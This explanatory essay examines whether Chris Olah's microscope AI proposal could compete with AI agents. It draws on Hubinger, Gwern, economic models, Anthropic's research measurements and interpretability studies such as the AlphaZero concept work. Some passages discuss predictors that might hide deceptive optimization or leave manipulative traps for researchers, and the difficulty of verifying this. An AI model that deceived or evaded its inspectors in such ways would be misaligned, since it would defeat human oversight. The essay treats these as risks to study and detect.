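# The competitiveness critique of Chris Olah's microscope AI proposal

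## What is microscope AI, and what does it mean to call it uncompetitive?

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting much of the benefit of advanced machine learning without letting a machine act on its own. Developers train a model to predict data, study its internals to find out what it has learned, and then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The proposal's best-known advocate is Chris Olah, who researches interpretability, the study of what neural networks have learned and how they compute.

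Most of the argument about the proposal is over whether developers who use AI only to learn from it could keep up with developers who deploy agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions with little or no human approval of each step. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger took up that question in 2019, when he wrote down Olah's views, and again in 2020, when he compared microscope AI with ten other proposals. Olah himself was more doubtful that they could keep up than one might expect from the idea's advocate.

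### The procedure

The fullest definition of microscope AI, in Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), has two steps. Developers first train a predictive model on data they want to understand, while using interpretability tools (Hubinger writes "transparency tools") to verify that the model performs no optimization. They then use the same kind of tools to work out what the model learned about the data, and use that understanding to guide human decisions.

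"Optimization" here means searching through possible options for the one that scores best on some objective. Hubinger illustrated it with a maze in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). One network might learn rules of thumb for when to turn left or right. Another might take in the whole maze, search through the paths and pick the best. The second network is an optimizer, and its developers cannot assume they know its objective, since many objectives would have led it to the exit of every training maze. Under the microscope proposal, developers halt if their tools find an optimizer, though it is an open problem whether anyone can cleanly separate a good model of the world from an optimizer.

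In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger reports that Olah uses Google Translate to explain how a microscope differs from more familiar kinds of AI. Google Translate is a tool that takes in a sentence and returns a translation, and its value is in that output. An oracle, which answers questions, is also useful for its output. But a network that translates well must hold a great deal of implicit knowledge about languages. An interface that gave people access to all of that knowledge would be a microscope, and they would use it to learn about the languages.

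The 2019 description is a little looser than the 2020 one, since it lets insights from the model inform action "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". In 2020 Hubinger wrote only of human decision-making. The serious competitiveness problem applies to this later version, because every decision has to wait for a person.

### Why avoid agents

Olah wants microscopes mostly to avoid accidents. In the comments on Hubinger's 2019 Alignment Forum post, a commenter called Ofer asked him whether he was assuming that agents trained by reinforcement learning are generally more dangerous than other models. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of its actions, while supervised and unsupervised learning fit a model to data. Olah said yes, adding that such agents have "a much wider range of accident concerns". He didn't list these concerns, but pointed to the reasoning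 of another commenter, Gurkenglas, who argued that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope builds an internal model of whatever situation people show it, and people then read that model.

In the same thread, Steven Byrnes argued that the important safety feature is that the system does not model the downstream consequences of its outputs. Without such a model, it cannot choose an output for its effect on a reader, so it cannot manipulate or deceive. No agent can have this property, since even a robot vacuuming a floor has to model what its motor commands will do. An oracle might have it, depending on how people built it. A microscope is more likely to have it, because people design its interface separately, after training has produced a model of the world.

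Ofer made a good objection, which was that a microscope has to be trained too. Training in effect rewards a language model for correctly answering "what is the next word?", so the incentive that Gurkenglas attributed to oracles is present in both cases. On Ofer's reading, a model is a microscope because of how people use it after training, and whether the training is safe is a separate matter. Byrnes likewise called it an open question whether a safe training procedure exists, and worried that an ambitious misaligned system could leave manipulative traps in the files that researchers would later inspect.

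Hubinger's position is somewhere in between. He agreed in the thread that unsupervised learning seems much safer than reinforcement learning, and noted in the post that more agentic set-ups seem more prone to produce optimizers inside the trained model. In the 2020 paper he added a theoretical worry, based on the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a predictor pushed towards perfect prediction may end up containing deceptive optimization. Hubinger concluded that microscope AI is therefore probably not "outer aligned", meaning that a model with the lowest possible error on its training objective would not necessarily be one that people would want. He did not think this ruled out the proposal. Christiano's argument relies on an idealized limit that no computer can reach, and a working check for optimization would catch the problem anyway. The safety case is therefore only that prediction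 looks safer than training an agent, and how much safer depends heavily on the check in the first step.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of microscope AI is older than the name. In January 2015 Olah published *Visualizing Representations*, an essay on looking inside neural networks with dimensionality reduction, a family of methods that turn points with hundreds of coordinates into a flat map while trying to preserve some of their structure, such as which points are neighbors. One of his maps showed a random subset of English Wikipedia. A network had learned a list of numbers for each article by predicting which words occur in it, and the map put articles with similar numbers close together. Sports, music, films, species and science took up most of the map. By looking at what the network had learned, Olah discovered that sports made up more of Wikipedia than he had expected, and he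 suggested this was because individual athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often get their own articles.

Olah compared the method to a telescope. An astronomer learns something about the telescope by using it, "but the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". He concluded more generally that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on, and he thought that using neural networks to visualize data was an almost entirely unexplored idea.

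Another example in the essay gives less support to the telescope idea. Olah mapped how an English-to-French translation network internally represents whole sentences when it has read the English and is about to begin the French. The first word of the sentence dominated these representations. Olah found this surprising and suggested several reasons, including that the network was choosing its first French word at that moment. This finding is about the network and would be of little use to a student of French. An interface to all the linguistic knowledge in a translation system would have to show users far more about the two languages.

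In his comments on Hubinger's post, Olah wrote that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea of microscope AI, and that Nick Cammarata coined the term. He attributed whatever seemed new in his outlook more to a community around *Distill*, the machine learning journal he had founded, than to himself.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Carter and Nielsen in *Distill*, contrasts two visions of computing. Artificial intelligence research has typically aimed to hand whole intellectual tasks over to machines. The other tradition, which took shape with the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal, aims to extend what people can do themselves. Carter and Nielsen wanted to use machine learning models for this second purpose, through interfaces that let people work with a model's internal representations.

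Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. The model behind it learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe a letter of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 4,096 values, with only 40 numbers. To make a control for boldness, one averages the 40-number codes of some bold fonts, averages the codes of some non-bold fonts, and takes the difference. Any font can then be made bolder by adding a multiple of that difference to its code:

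new code = old code + *a* × (average bold code − average non-bold code)

where a larger *a* gives a bolder letter. The tool does more than thicken the strokes. As an "A" gets bolder, the tool moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner edges more slowly than the outer ones, which keeps the enclosed space open and the letter legible. Professional designers often do the same. Nobody programmed the rule; the model picked it up from examples, and the interface put it within reach of amateurs.

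This shows what Olah was after, though it is not yet a microscope in the strict sense, since the user still works with letters that the model generates. It also shows one of the hazards: a pattern people find in a model may be a fact about the world or a quirk of the sample, and they have to find out which. Carter and Nielsen mention face models in which adding a "smile" also makes the face look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training photographs.

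### Two kinds of competitiveness

In everyday use, "uncompetitive" can mean that something costs too much to make or that it does too little once made. Hubinger gave each meaning its own name.

A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals, or a group of such teams, could build AI that way without completely losing the lead. The resources that matter include time, effort, energy, computing power and data. A proposal is performance-competitive if the finished system would satisfy the uses for which people want advanced AI, such as filling the economic niches they expect artificial general intelligence to fill.

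Microscope AI could fail either test without failing the other. Hubinger counted the work of extracting a model's knowledge as part of training competitiveness, so a team that can train an excellent predictor but needs ten years to understand it fails that test. If the team could instead extract all of that knowledge effortlessly, it would have very well-informed people but no agents, so it could not supply a customer who wanted a machine to run a factory overnight. That would be a failure of performance competitiveness, which Hubinger called "perhaps the biggest question mark" over the proposal.

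Hubinger argues that competitiveness matters to people concerned with safety. He gives the example of doing nothing, which has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe but which he called "equally unacceptable" because it leaves the world exactly where it would have been. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI is going to arrive on some default timeline, and that safety work should offer a better way of building it. If developers pass over a safe system in favor of agents, the danger from those agents remains.

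He named several ways a safe AI could lower the overall risk: it could show other developers how to build such systems safely, help researchers align the next generation of AI, or give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they could prevent others from building something dangerous. Each of these requires the AI to be good at something different. To help with alignment research, a microscope only needs to be useful for that kind of work. To set an example that others follow, it has to appeal to companies with customers. To provide a decisive advantage, it has to let its owners outdo everybody, including those with agents. Calling microscope AI "uncompetitive" therefore means little unless we know which of these it was supposed to achieve.

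The argument also assumes that developers are racing each other. Hubinger excluded from his comparison the possibility that the world would coordinate to not build advanced AI at all, which he treated as a different sort of solution. If developers agreed to hold agents back, a slow and safe method would not have to compete with them.

### Who said what, and when

Hubinger published his account of Olah's views on November 1, 2019, after many exchanges with Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team, at the time. Hubinger warned at the top that everything in the post was his interpretation of what Olah believed, "not necessarily what he actually believes". Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views", and added that not all of his colleagues would share those views, especially on safety and strategy. His reply is good evidence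 for the broad picture but weaker evidence for any particular phrase, since he approved the description as a whole rather than line by line.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes four ways Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer, and he ranked microscopes last in importance. The first was auditing, which means inspecting a model before release and starting over if it has learned the wrong thing. The second was deliberate design, which means improving models by understanding why they work. The third was giving feedback during training on how a model reaches its answers, as well as on the answers themselves.

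Hubinger reported that Olah mostly agreed with the essayist Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools, and generally accepted that microscopes "are unlikely to be competitive", which is why he was mostly betting on the other three. Olah had a smaller hope that the machine learning community might turn away from agents. Hubinger also wrote that, even without such a shift, it might be possible to stick with microscopes for quite some time if interpretability tools were really good and the largest AI coalition had a strong lead over the next largest.

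Hubinger's paper on the two kinds of competitiveness is dated May 29, 2020, about seven months after the post. Olah's views as recorded in 2019 therefore cannot rebut the paper, but they do address the same basic doubt, which Hubinger had already raised in the post. Hubinger also did not present the 2020 version of microscope AI as Olah's own. He told readers to treat each of the 11 proposals as a version he had selected for analysis, which its proponents might not endorse.

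Olah returned to the subject in August 2021, after he had left OpenAI and helped start Anthropic. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared microscope AI with agents and oracles. He said he thought it was harder to achieve than either and "probably less competitive in some sense", this time making the concession in his own words. He also called the idea beautiful and said he just preferred it aesthetically.

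## Can better-informed humans replace AI agents?

Hubinger's biggest doubt about microscope AI was whether well-informed people could do the jobs that others would use agents for. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known argument that they could not, and Olah mostly accepts its conclusion.

### Gwern's two arguments, and Barak's reply

Gwern compares agents with tools, which leave the action to people. His economic argument is that a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. He relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the time. If the human step takes a share *h* of the total time, making everything else instantaneous makes the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. So if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, the system can become at most twice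 as fast, while a rival who removes the overseer doesn't face that limit.

The human may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution shrank largely to preparing openings before the game.

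All this applies even more strongly to microscope AI. A navigation app gives the driver a route, whereas microscope AI would only help the driver understand traffic better, and the driver would still have to work out the route.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. Researchers who can stop a medical trial once the results are clear often need only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would use. Similarly, a machine learning system does better if it can choose which examples to train on, how much computation to spend on a hard case, and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

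His idea of an action is very broad, though. It includes attention, the mechanism by which a network weights some parts of its input more than others. Language models trained purely to predict text use attention throughout. It also includes choosing the training data and the network's design, which human researchers can do. A microscope could have these benefits without acting in the world, but it clearly could not learn from the results of its own actions.

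The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that this loss is large. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting a fixed body of text or other data. Acting and then waiting for a reward is too slow to do for each of the trillions of steps in training a large model. Barak describes a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 as a predictor, which accounts for 99.9% of the computing power used, plus a little further training and instructions that turn it into a trader.

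If Barak is right, people who study the predictor have access to nearly all of the intelligence, but they might still earn less from it than the owner of the trading agent. Barak accepts that tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits, and he doesn't argue that humans must always stay in the loop. His reply addresses Gwern's argument about intelligence but not the economic one. The two also disagree less about intelligence than they seem to, since Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and recommends it for learning to control things.

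Barak's 99.9% figure also dates from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reinforcement learning has become more important since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024, roughly when the leading labs turned to reasoning models and put more into reinforcement learning. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that these changes caused the acceleration. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the usual measure of how well a model predicts text takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also writes that this measure can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, so prediction is still the foundation. A microscope trained only on prediction would probably lack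 some of the best current models' abilities. It is unclear how much of what it lacked would be knowledge that people could read and how much would be skill in using that knowledge.

### Which jobs need an agent?

Hubinger thought the answer depends on what people want advanced AI for. If they need fine motor control, he wrote, microscope AI is "unlikely to get you there". A robot hand that catches a slipping glass has to correct its grip within a fraction of a second, and even a person with a perfect theory of grasping would react too slowly to control it.

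He also ruled out microscope AI for low-level decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them is too expensive, such as checking each of millions of card payments for fraud. For these decisions, he rated microscopes below amplification, a family of proposals that train a model to imitate a person who has the model's help. The trained model can then make the decisions by itself.

Hubinger gave microscopes "a good chance", however, if advanced AI is mainly used for high-level work, such as that of chief executives or AI researchers. He saw these jobs as involving a few decisions that have to be very good, so paying a human to make them costs comparatively little. Amdahl's law is also less of a problem. If a board takes a month to choose a factory site and builders then need three years, an agent that chose instantly would shorten the project by less than 3%.

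Hubinger added that there might be a market premium on human decision-makers, perhaps because other people find it easier to negotiate and work with them. The evidence on how people use AI gives this only weak support. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of companies working with Anthropic's model Claude used it to do entire pieces of work. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) covered a later study of roughly 250,000 conversations, in which researchers found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. Claude's users do not seem to be keeping the important work for themselves, though they may still make the final decisions, and people may well prefer to negotiate a merger with a human.

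### A cost comparison

A simple calculation shows why the number of decisions matters so much. All the figures in it are invented for illustration. A microscope costs *E* for extraction, plus *h* in human time for each decision. An agent costs *A* to build, plus *c* for each decision. For *N* decisions:

microscope = *E* + *N*·*h*

agent = *A* + *N*·*c*

| | 50 large decisions | 10 million small decisions |
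|---|---|---|
| Extraction | $10 million | $10 million |
| Human time | 50 × $2,000 = $100,000 | 10 million × $5 = $50 million |
| Microscope, total | $10.1 million | $60 million |
| Agent, running cost only | at most a similar $100,000 if it is no dearer than the human | 10 million × $0.10 = $1 million |

Human time adds only 1% to the microscope's cost when there are 50 decisions, so which option is cheaper depends on whether extraction costs less than building an agent. With 10 million decisions, human time costs five times as much as extraction, and the agent is cheaper unless it costs more than $59 million to build.

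The calculation assumes that the person and the agent make equally good decisions. This assumption matters most when the decisions are large, which is the case that favors microscopes. If each of the 50 large decisions has $100 million at stake, an agent that did just 1% better would earn its owner an extra $50 million, several times the whole cost of the microscope. A well-informed person who did 1% better than the agent would earn the same amount. Hubinger shows that human time is affordable for large decisions, but his argument also requires that a person who has studied the model decide about as well as an agent would.

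For the other jobs, he suggested that microscopes might give people the knowledge to build other systems safely, and that those systems could do the work. If engineers spend $5 million turning what they have learned into a program that makes the small decisions at $0.10 each, the total falls from $60 million to $16 million. But a program that makes 10 million decisions without human approval is itself an agent. Proponents have to hope that it is a safer one because its builders understand why it works. That seems realistic for a fraud filter with rules that people can write down, but less so for motor control if the only way to build a good controller is to train another network.

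The agent's costs so far leave out accidents. Suppose the agent costs $10 million to build, which brings its total for the small decisions to $11 million, and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so the agent costs society $111 million. The microscope costs $60 million if it is harmless, so society should prefer it.

The developer may still prefer the agent. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first or because most victims could never prove who harmed them, its expected bill is $21 million and the agent looks cheaper. With these figures, the developer would have to bear about half of the expected harm for the microscope to be cheaper. Holding back alone also gives a developer little protection, since a rival's agent can cause the same accident. Gwern accepts that regulation and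 the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, tried to estimate how strong this pressure is for a whole economy. Sytsma compared a "Tool World", where AI only ever assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and make more copies of itself. Output in the two worlds is:

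Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*T* × *L*)^(1−α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*T* × (*L* + ω*M*))^(1−α)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital, *T* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers and α is capital's share of output. In Tool World, AI can raise output only by helping researchers improve *T*. Agent World also has *M* AI agents, each of which does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The number of agents grows as the economy invests in computing hardware, while the number of people grows slowly in both worlds.

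Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A few extreme runs, in which Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude ahead, seem to have raised that last figure a lot. Over 20 years, a steady advantage of 3.8 points would only about double an economy's relative size, and one of 2.6 points would make it about two-thirds larger. In about 2% of runs Tool World grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

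Sytsma intended these numbers as an upper bound on what agents could add. The model assumes that developers have solved alignment, that the transition costs nothing, that no political backlash slows it down, and that agents are perfect substitutes for human labor. It also limits Tool World by the size of the human population, so Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising. A microscope would belong in Tool World, where AI adds an average of only 0.2 points a year to growth. Extracted knowledge might be worth more than that, which would narrow the gap.

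Sytsma also calculated that the unmodeled benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost growth through 2045, depending on how much people dislike risk. Someone who takes the danger of a global catastrophe seriously could easily think safety is worth this much. But a company deciding whether to deploy an agent would see the growth in its own revenue, while most of the safety benefit would go to other people.

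### AI research as a test

AI research is a good test case because Hubinger named it in 2020 as a job that microscopes might be able to handle, and there are now figures on how much of it AI does. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work. That share had risen from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). As of August, AI also collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, though Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured.

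Agents have gone further in coding. Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Both measures have weaknesses. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, and more code does not mean proportionally more progress. In June 2026, when code per engineer was up only eightfold, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. But the history in that article favors agents over tools. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 through 2024, when Claude could at most suggest code for people to copy and paste. It began to climb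 in 2025, when Claude started running code itself. The models were improving at the same time, so agency may not explain all of the increase, but Gwern's economic argument predicts this pattern.

Part of research consists of a few large decisions, such as which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic described these as areas where humans still had an advantage. But it also described the daily work of research as largely a chain of "next-step decisions", and argued that most progress between rare breakthroughs comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

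An Anthropic experiment shows how many steps research can involve. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. A team with only a microscope might have chosen a better problem, but it would have had to do those 800 hours of work without agents.

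Agents may also be getting better at the judgments in between. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the human's choice 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, this does not show that the model has better judgment overall, but it does suggest that the human advantage is shrinking.

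An outside assessment by the independent evaluator METR gives human judgment a larger role. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to AI. The speedup estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Globaia's summary adds that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

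A roughly twofold speedup is small next to a 45-fold rise in code. The two figures have different baselines, but Amdahl's law would explain the gap if most of the time now goes to something other than writing code. If it goes to human judgment, better understanding could be very valuable. If it goes to waiting for computing power, a microscope would help only by letting researchers identify experiments they can skip.

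The remaining human supervision is also much looser than the kind microscope AI requires. Reuters reported that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Checking a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take more than 17,000 people working full time, so software must do nearly all of this screening. People set goals and review results, while the agents take most of the steps on their own. Anthropic expects even this human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

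Human knowledge is still useful when people work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise. Insights from a microscope would probably help in the same way, but they would help a team that has agents at least as much as one that has given them up.

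## Can people extract what a model has learned quickly and cheaply enough?

Even where well-informed people could do an agent's job, someone first has to get the information out of the model. On training competitiveness, Hubinger thought developers could probably train powerful predictors competitively, citing the success of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He left open whether they could also extract what the predictors had learned at a competitive cost, which he expected to depend heavily on the interpretability tools available at the time.

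Hubinger was right about training predictors, but leading developers now follow prediction with reinforcement learning, so a microscope developer has to choose which version of a model to study. The version from before reinforcement learning costs little extra if a lab is training one anyway, but it is weaker. Reinforcement learning has pushed the finished model towards achieving outcomes, so that version is less likely to pass a check for optimization. Hubinger allowed for this when he discussed another of the 11 proposals, writing that if reinforcement learning is necessary to do anything powerful, whether language modeling is easier is "a moot point".

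### Checking that a model only predicts

The check for optimization is a cost in itself, and one that a developer of agents can skip. Hubinger wasn't sure that it even makes sense. Suppose a model of the world can answer the question "what is the best action for agent A to take in state *x*?" If *u* measures how good an outcome is for A, the model has to find

best action = argmax over *a* of E[*u* | *x*, *a*]

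which is the action *a* with the highest expected value of *u*. To get this right in situations it has never seen, the model has to compare actions somehow, and comparing actions to find the best one is optimization. A model that predicts the moves of strong chess players has the same problem, since it has to work out which moves are strong.

Hubinger suggested that developers could rule out such questions, make sure that the model estimates the answers without optimizing, or find some other way to make the questions safe. Ruling them out would exclude much that people want to understand, because markets, elections and wars all consist of agents choosing actions. Estimating without optimizing seems more promising, since a model can do much of the estimating with rules of thumb, but someone would have to confirm that the model has learned only rules of thumb.

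In practice, the tools also have to catch optimization before the model becomes able to hide it. Proving that something is absent from a model takes a much more complete understanding than learning something new from it. A biologist who learns one fact from a model benefits even if the other 99% of it stays obscure, but a team trying to certify that the model contains no optimizer cannot ignore that 99%.

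Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer expects this kind of complete understanding in time. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he had once hoped to fully reverse-engineer models, but that they are too complex and messy for anyone to guarantee something like "this model isn't deceptive". He added that no other safety method will give guarantees either. If he is right, a developer who insisted on Hubinger's first step would still be checking its model when its rivals deployed theirs.

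### Olah's curve

Olah was more hopeful. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thought people could turn a neural network into something like readable computer code, which might be as long as the Linux kernel but would be faithful to the network. In the comments, his colleague Gabriel Goh suggested a demanding test of faithfulness, in which the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy.

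How hard it is to extract what a model has learned depends on how interpretability changes as models improve, and Olah drew a conjectured curve of that change. Simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand because one can read off their coefficients. Somewhat larger models are hard to understand. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones. More powerful models can express the proper concepts, which makes them easier to understand again. He had noticed this in image recognition, where InceptionV1 was more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet. He expected interpretability to keep improving until models reached roughly human level, after which they would use concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien.

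This helps auditing, which can benefit throughout the range where models become easier to interpret as they grow more capable. It helps microscope AI less, because people get the most from a microscope when the model knows things they don't, and that is where models start to become harder to interpret. Hubinger thought this decline might only reflect the limits of unaided human readers, and that people with AI help might be able to interpret models beyond that point.

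Ofer asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman go program, would sit on the curve. Olah said he could only offer "wild speculation" without studying it. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped that people could understand them with effort. He meant the downward slope to describe such concepts, which are very useful once someone has internalized them but take more and more work to grasp.

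Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, objected that a concept can be clear but still hard to recover. For example, humans easily understand human concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to reconstruct them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Olah's team had also made its progress by manually inspecting weights and neurons, which Filan did not expect to scale.

Later evidence supports Olah's optimism more than his explanation. Nick Cammarata, who coined the term "microscope AI" and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, revisited InceptionV1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The size of the model and its training data had not changed, so a simple lack of capacity cannot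 have been the problem. Cammarata blames architectural flaws and weak tools, and believes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Not everyone is convinced, as the title of The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) shows. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) gives Cammarata some support, separately finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Labeling every neuron would still answer only part of Filan's objection, because much of what a network has learned is in how its neurons work together.

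Superhuman ability and alien concepts seem less closely linked than Olah's curve suggests. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. Small models can also use alien methods. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person would simply carry. Researchers eventually worked out what it was doing, which is roughly what Olah hoped for with AlphaGo Zero.

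### What go and chess players have learned

Filan suggested go as a test of microscope AI. By the time of the review, go players had had free programs stronger than AlphaGo for a couple of years and had learned a lot from their outputs. They had changed their minds about which corner sequences favor which player, and they reviewed their games using the programs' recommended moves and estimated chances of winning. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about go from the programs' internals, despite some research on visualizing them. People didn't even know whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of go that humans have worked out satisfactorily. Filan couldn't tell whether the approach had failed or whether too few people had tried it.

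Researchers have had more success with chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts AlphaZero had learned that humans lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line:

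minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺(*t*) and *z*⁻(*t*) are the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred and the rejected line, and *v* is the concept. Minimizing ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

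Most of the concepts the researchers found this way were useless or already familiar. To filter them, they took an early version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned a concept, trained it on positions that illustrate the concept, and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could explain those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

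Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
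| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since those counts imply at least 0.3 when it is calculated across concepts, but even with the larger error the gain would probably be more than luck. The scores may understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the second set of puzzles and then chose another, according to the earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

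The bigger weakness is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues did run a control with the AI student, which improved less when taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they acknowledge that the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned in the first round to look for strange moves.

It is also unclear how much analyzing AlphaZero's internals helped the grandmasters. The researchers never gave them a name or description for any concept, and the method does not produce one. The players learned from AlphaZero's moves, as go players had learned from their programs, and the work on the internals only determined which moves they saw. Comparing them with a second group that studied equally difficult AlphaZero positions, chosen without looking inside the network, would have shown how much the analysis helped.

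AlphaZero would also fail Hubinger's first step, because it learned by reinforcement learning and explicitly searches for good moves. The method for finding concepts relies on that search. So one of the best demonstrations that people can learn from a model's internals used the kind of system that microscope AI was supposed to avoid.

### Discoveries in biology

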